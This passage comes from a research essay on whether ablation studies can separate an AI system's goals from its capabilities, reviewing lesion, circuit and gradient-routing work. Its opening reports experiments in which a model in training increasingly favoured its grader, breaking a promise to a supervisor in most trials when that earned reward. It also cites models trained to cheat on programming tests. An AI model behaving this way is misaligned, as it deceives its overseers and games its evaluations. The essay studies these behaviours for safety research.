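To validate the test, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model served. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but the results don't clearly show that the test can detect loyalty to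 users in every setting.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run for a version of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. Its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little. If later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents, those other preferences should probably have strengthened too.

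Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either the grader as valuing task completion and the leadership as valuing honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
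| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For coding style, Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds, ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)), because percentages near 0 or 100 can't move much closer to those limits. On that scale, the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke its promise. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, but the percentages come from about 300 trials per condition.

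The late version was honest 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Changing that belief showed that its honesty depended on what it thought would earn a high score. This is better evidence about its goal than any number of honest answers, which on their own might suggest a strong disposition to keep its promises.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training probably did more than teach them a few specific ways to cheat.

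The test avoids the problems of a lesion but has other limitations. Training on the documents produces a new model, and Højmark and colleagues did not check broadly whether it differed from the original in other ways. A gap of zero could also mean that the model didn't recall the documents during the task, which happened fairly often in some settings. The evidence that siding with the grader increases during training comes from only one run.

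The test also doesn't show where in the model a tendency to serve the grader is located. The tendency could come from one small component or be spread over most of the weights, and the gap would be the same. And the test doesn't distinguish a model that values a high score for its own sake from one that wants a high score to avoid further changes to its weights, because the two would behave alike as long as they believed a grader was watching.

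## Comparing the cases: what an ablation study would have to show

None of the cases so far shows that a system's goals and capabilities rest on separate parts, but they fall short for different reasons.

| Case | Damage | Both halves in one system? | Cross-over? | How researchers chose the lesion | Goal measure | Separation built in? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients HM and KF | Inner temporal lobes; left side of the brain | No, two people | Yes | Surgery and an accident | None | No |
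| Network that draws loops and spirals | Mostly excitatory or mostly inhibitory connections | Yes | Yes | By type of connection | None | No |
| Network that inflects words | 3% of connections | Yes | Yes, in extreme pairs | At random, then by result | None | No |
| Reading network | Input connections or clean-up loop | Yes | Yes, on average | At random within a chosen place | None | Partly |
| Rats | Prelimbic or infralimbic cortex | No, different rats | Yes, but from one measurement | By brain region | Devaluation of food | No |
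| Game-playing agents | Signals for cheese or for buzzsaws | No, different agents | Nobody tested it | By response to the object | Route at a fork | No |
| Robot controllers | Features of the vision-language network or the action expert | Yes | Yes, but weak | By network | Success at the instructed task | Yes |
| Language models | Directions for dispositions; attention heads for language | No, separate studies | Nobody tested it | By contrasting answers or searching for symptoms | Ratings of answers | No |

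The clearest cross-overs come from cases that did not measure goals. The robot cases come closest to a full test, but a robot's success at an instructed task depends on its skill as well as on choosing the right task. The best measure of a language model's goals came from changing the model's beliefs about its grader, without lesioning the model.

These weaknesses suggest nine tests for a future study.

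| Test | Rival explanation it removes | Rival explanation it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make both lesions in copies of one network | The two systems already differed before the damage | Both scores depend on the same parts |
| Look for a cross-over at several levels of damage | Both scores use one resource but need different amounts of it | Both scores use the same two parts in different proportions |
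| Choose the parts on one set of data and test on another | The lesion fits quirks of particular examples | The parts serve something that only accompanies the goal |
| Compare with random lesions of the same size | Any damage of that size would do the same | The parts matter for nearly every task |
| Repeat in several separately trained networks | One training run had an unusual outcome | The result depends on the data or design the networks share |
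| Measure the goal with skill held fixed | A loss of skill looks like a loss of the goal | The agent can't perceive the target or its value |
| Move the supposed goal part's activity into a new context | The part only triggers a practised movement | The part carries a belief, not a goal |
| Test outside the training conditions | Two mechanisms give the same behaviour in familiar conditions | They differ in conditions that nobody tried |
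| Check for compensation | A backup hid the damage to one score | Several backups hid it together |

### An invented experiment

Suppose an agent collects red and blue fuel cells, and a gauge on its screen shows which colour currently works. A researcher suspects that one group of units, G, selects the target and that another group, N, finds the way to it. The researcher removes 20%, 50% or 80% of either G or N in separate copies of the agent.

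To measure the goal, the researcher puts a red cell and a blue cell one step away on opposite sides of the agent, so that taking either requires hardly any skill. If *R* is the percentage of trials in which the agent takes the red cell,

goal score = R(red works) − R(blue works)

An agent that always follows the gauge gets a goal score of 100, and one that ignores it gets 0. The capability score is the percentage of trials in which the agent takes a shortest route to a single working cell at the far end of a maze. The table shows three possible outcomes, with the goal score first.

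| Units removed | One resource | Two shared components | Separate parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 20% of G | 100 / 60 | 86 / 94 | 81 / 99 |
| 50% of G | 25 / 45 | 65 / 85 | 52 / 100 |
| 80% of G | 0 / 30 | 44 / 76 | 19 / 98 |
| 20% of N | 100 / 90 | 94 / 86 | 100 / 79 |
| 50% of N | 100 / 75 | 85 / 65 | 98 / 51 |
| 80% of N | 100 / 60 | 76 / 44 | 99 / 22 |

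In the one-resource column, removing 80% of G leaves the goal score 30 points below the capability score, while removing 80% of N leaves it 40 points above. Although these look like opposite deficits, the copy with damage to N does better on both scores. Removing only 20% of G has exactly the same effect as removing 80% of N. All the results fit a single resource, with more of it in G than in N.

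The scores for two shared components come from a simple mixture. If *a* and *b* are the percentages of G and N that remain,

goal = 0.7a + 0.3b

capability = 0.3a + 0.7b

The scores cross over at every level of damage, so a single shared resource can't explain them. But each lesion also lowers the other score 43% as much as its main one.

In the last column, the other score never falls by more than 2 points. If the researcher ran 400 trials, a capability score of 98 would mean the true loss was probably less than 4 points, compared with 24 for the shared components. This result favours separate parts, though it doesn't show how large they are. The researcher could estimate their size by making random lesions elsewhere in the network. If most of these lesions lowered both scores, most of the network would be shared, even though G and N were separate.

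The same column could also come from a single setting that G raises and N lowers, as with the feedback in the network that draws loops and spirals. To check, the researcher could make both 80% lesions in one copy. Both scores should be about 20 if the parts are separate, but higher if the lesions push one setting in opposite directions, because their effects would partly cancel.

As in any devaluation test, the lesion might only have stopped the agent from reading the gauge. To check, the researcher could train the agent before the lesions to report the working colour by pressing one of two switches. The switches would also help with a patching test, in which the researcher takes G's activity from a run where blue works and inserts it into a run where red works. The second run would use an unfamiliar maze with the direct path to the blue cell blocked. If the agent finds a way round to the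 blue cell but still reports that red works, G probably sets the target. If the report also changes to blue, G may carry the agent's belief about the gauge.

Testing in unfamiliar mazes matters for the lesions too, because blocking one of the robots' two routes made almost no difference in familiar scenes. Even then, someone could explain every result by pairing a different reward with a different planner, but that explanation would need a new coincidence for each test.

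### Controls for the choice of lesion

A random lesion of the same size is a weaker control than it seems. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five language models. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers identify as responsible for a task. For each of six tasks, including addition and school science questions, they used 1,000 examples to choose the circuit and 200 others to test it.

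For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit of attention heads and larger processing blocks did more harm than ablating the same number and types of components at random. But ablating another task's circuit usually did about as much harm as ablating the task's own. The average difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits contained components that many tasks needed. A study of goals should therefore also compare its ablation with ablations aimed at unrelated behaviours.

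The result changed when Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons. Ablating a task's own circuit then did 29.4 points more harm than ablating another task's, or 26.8 with the other method. But different examples of the same task used mostly different neurons. Neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Whether a study finds separate parts can depend on the size of the parts it examines, so it should report that size and preferably test more than one.

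A random control can also mislead. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to confine reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, to a removable part of a model. A direction in the model's activity determined which training examples went to that part. A direction that contrasted hacking with honest solutions reduced the rate of hacking from 0.323 to zero, but so did a direction that contrasted vampires with werewolves. A random direction reduced it only to 0.094, so a comparison with the random direction alone would have suggested that the content of the first direction mattered.

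Whatever the explanation, the random direction was not a fair comparison, because it lay outside the part of activation space that the method used. The vampire direction was a better control because it lay inside that part, as the real direction did. The search suggested earlier, for a difference between prompts with an odd and an even number of letters, would provide a similar control.

### Backups and heavy damage

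Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found an example of compensation in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The task was to work out which of two people receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They identified three connections that seemed to matter and removed them from the full model in every combination.

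| Connections removed | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Someone who removed one connection at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Testing pairs reveals the mistake, and this is practical in a model with 144 attention heads and 12 other processing blocks, which has 12,090 pairs. But the same model has 620,620 sets of three, and modern models have far more parts, so in practice a researcher can test only the combinations that seem most likely to matter.

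The scores in the last two rows are also odd because they are below the 50% that guessing between two names would give. The damage did more than remove the answer, since the model then chose the wrong name more often than the right one.

Thomas, Purser and colleagues, in *Are imaging and lesioning convergent methods for assessing functional specialisation?*, suggest one way that damage can produce a preference. Units in their network had resting levels of activity that reflected their most frequent outputs in training. When the researchers cut off all input, the network's output was still closer to the past tenses of very frequent irregular verbs (average error 0.451) than to those of regular verbs (0.492).

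A heavily lesioned agent might fall back on the move it made most often in training. If it always went to the top right, a researcher could mistake this default for a new goal. Intermediate levels of damage help because the agent still responds to its input, and the researcher can see whether its behaviour drifts towards the default.

### When several explanations fit one network

Even if G passed every test and a study concluded that it was the agent's goal part, another researcher might find a different part of the same network that passed just as well.

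*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed that incompatible explanations can fit the same network perfectly, even when the network is small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. Many different circuits within it did the task perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. When the researchers tested proposed algorithms by changing the network's activity and checking that its output changed as each algorithm predicted, two incompatible algorithms passed perfectly.

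Larger networks have the same problem. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do the two-name task on their own, and penalised any overlap with circuits they had already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both got every answer right. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance. Removing either circuit left the rest of the model at 46% accuracy, close to guessing, even though most of the other circuit remained. Each circuit would therefore pass the usual tests of being sufficient and necessary, though neither is the only mechanism that can do the task.

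The choice of method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani found that two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit.

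Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a copying task, such as continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the words or word fragments were, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common items looked different, but the connections that seemed specific to one frequency group generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

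*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that circuits found with different but defensible choices of method agree in function barely more than chance would predict. The circuits still varied less than random circuits of the same size (0.27 against 0.42 on the paper's measure of instability), so they are not arbitrary. The two papers use different tasks and measures, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

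These findings count against calling G *the* goal part, but they don't refute the claim that changing G changes the goal and leaves the skill intact. A developer who wants to give the agent a new goal may need only one part that reliably redirects it, but a developer who wants to be sure that an unwanted goal is gone would need to find every part that could support it.

### Trying the tests on networks with a known structure

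A set of tests could wrongly find separate parts, or miss parts that exist. Researchers can estimate both kinds of error by running the tests on networks whose structure they already know.

Makou and colleagues did this for their copying study. They trained small networks to switch between two rules on cue, either copying an item from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and giving a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components in six networks, and their circuit-finding method then detected the difference in all six. They are therefore less likely to have missed a similar division in the language models, although they could have missed very small differences.

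Gradient routing goes further by letting the experimenter choose where a network learns something. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. In gradient routing, a mask controls which parts of the network learn from which examples. In the version by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the update to a weight *w* is

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

where *L* is the error on the example, *η* sets the size of the step and *m* is 1 if the weight may learn from that example and 0 if it may not.

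Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, trained an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond and a ghost. The agent had two small expert networks and a third network that set how much each expert contributed. When the trainers could see which square the agent had reached, only the expert for that square learned from the episode. When the trainers later switched off the ghost expert, the agent headed for the diamond, even if they had been able to see the outcome for only a small share of squares. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when the trainers could see it and to go to nearby ghosts when they could not.

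The experiment comes close to building a goal that developers can remove. However, each expert received the whole grid as input, so each may have learned its own way of navigating. The ghost expert could then contain both the skill of reaching ghosts and the tendency to seek them.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, show that networks learn the same skill twice. They trained a network to add two pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, each with its own inputs and outputs. They then froze the weights and trained a mask that kept or removed each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights, to find a set that could compute one of the sums on its own. Inverting the mask removes that set and keeps the rest. The table shows the results for a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps.

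| Weights removed | *a* + *b* correct | *c* + *d* correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for *a* + *b* | 2% | 100% |
| Those needed for *c* + *d* | 99% | 2% |

This is almost a perfect double dissociation, and the parts are separate, but both do addition. Csordás and colleagues found that whether two tasks shared parts of the network depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation. A study of goals and capabilities should therefore measure both on tasks with the same kind of screen and the same moves. Otherwise it may only find that the network handles two sources of input separately.

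Masks also allow a researcher to measure how much two functions share. If *A* and *B* are the sets of weights that two tasks need, Csordás and colleagues calculate

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoMin = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

In another of their experiments, multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Suppose addition needed 1,000 weights and multiplication used all of them plus 2,800 others. IoU would be 0.26, which suggests fairly little sharing, but IoMin would be 1, because addition would have no weights of its own. Reporting both would help in the invented experiment, where selecting a target might need far fewer weights than finding a route. The results would still depend on which of several adequate masks the training found.

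Gradient routing also shows how a test could miss a part that exists. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 700 million weights so that what it learned from 20 virology-related words and word fragments went mainly to a chosen group of units. Ablating these units raised prediction error by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so by that measure the units were not specific to virology. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two virology examples. Afterward, its error was 0.18 above the original level on virology texts but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

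The ablation had evidently disrupted the whole network, which hid the specific loss. Brief repair training can reveal such a loss, but retraining can also create or reverse a dissociation in networks with little spare capacity. A study that uses repair training should give the same training to copies of the network with random lesions.

Training a goal into a chosen part of a network may be harder than training knowledge of virology into one. *Selective modularity: a research agenda* points out that the early language experiments assigned single words to a part of the network regardless of context, and that some concepts are too abstract for this method. A goal such as winning the user's approval is probably too abstract for it, since the goal can influence any word.

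Thomas and colleagues used a network with two built-in routes to test whether lesions and brain imaging identify the same specialisation. A direct route connected the input to the output, and an indirect route passed through 20 hidden units. They trained 12 copies, each with different starting weights, to form past tenses, then removed half the connections in one route. For comparison, they simulated a brain scan by multiplying each unit's activity by the strength of its connections and adding up the results for each route.

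| Half the connections removed from | Regular verbs correct | Frequent irregular verbs correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route | 55.8% | 47.3% |
| Indirect route | 76.5% | 29.0% |

The lesions showed that irregular verbs depended more on the indirect route, as theory predicted. The simulated scan suggested the opposite, because irregular verbs increased activity more in the direct route. In the indirect route, the two kinds of verb differed mainly in their patterns of activity, which can't be seen in the totals. Researchers who choose their lesions by finding the most active units could therefore miss the part that matters most. The lesion results gave the correct direction of the difference, but each lesion considerably impaired both kinds of verb, as with the two shared components in the invented experiment.

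### After further training

A study that passed all nine tests would show that someone can change the agent's goal and its skill independently, in that network and in conditions like those tested. That separation might not survive further training, because ordinary training can change every weight and nothing confines what the agent learns about targets to G.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much retraining it took to restore knowledge removed from a language model. They confined the model's knowledge of biology to chosen weights during training, set those weights to zero and then trained the model on biology again. It needed 92 million tokens, or pieces of text, to get back to the baseline. A model trained without articles on biology and related subjects needed the same amount, so by this measure the ablation worked about as well as never teaching the model biology. A model whose developers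 had tried to remove the knowledge after ordinary training needed only 13 million tokens, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there.

The same comparison could help show whether an ablation has removed a goal or only suppressed it. If the agent relearns its old goal much faster than a similar agent learns it for the first time, some of what supported the goal was probably still in the network. But slow relearning doesn't guarantee that the goal will return to the same place. The masks that confined the biology were part of the original training, and without them new learning can spread anywhere. The developer would have to repeat the lesion tests after each substantial round of training, and search for the goal part again if G no longer passed.
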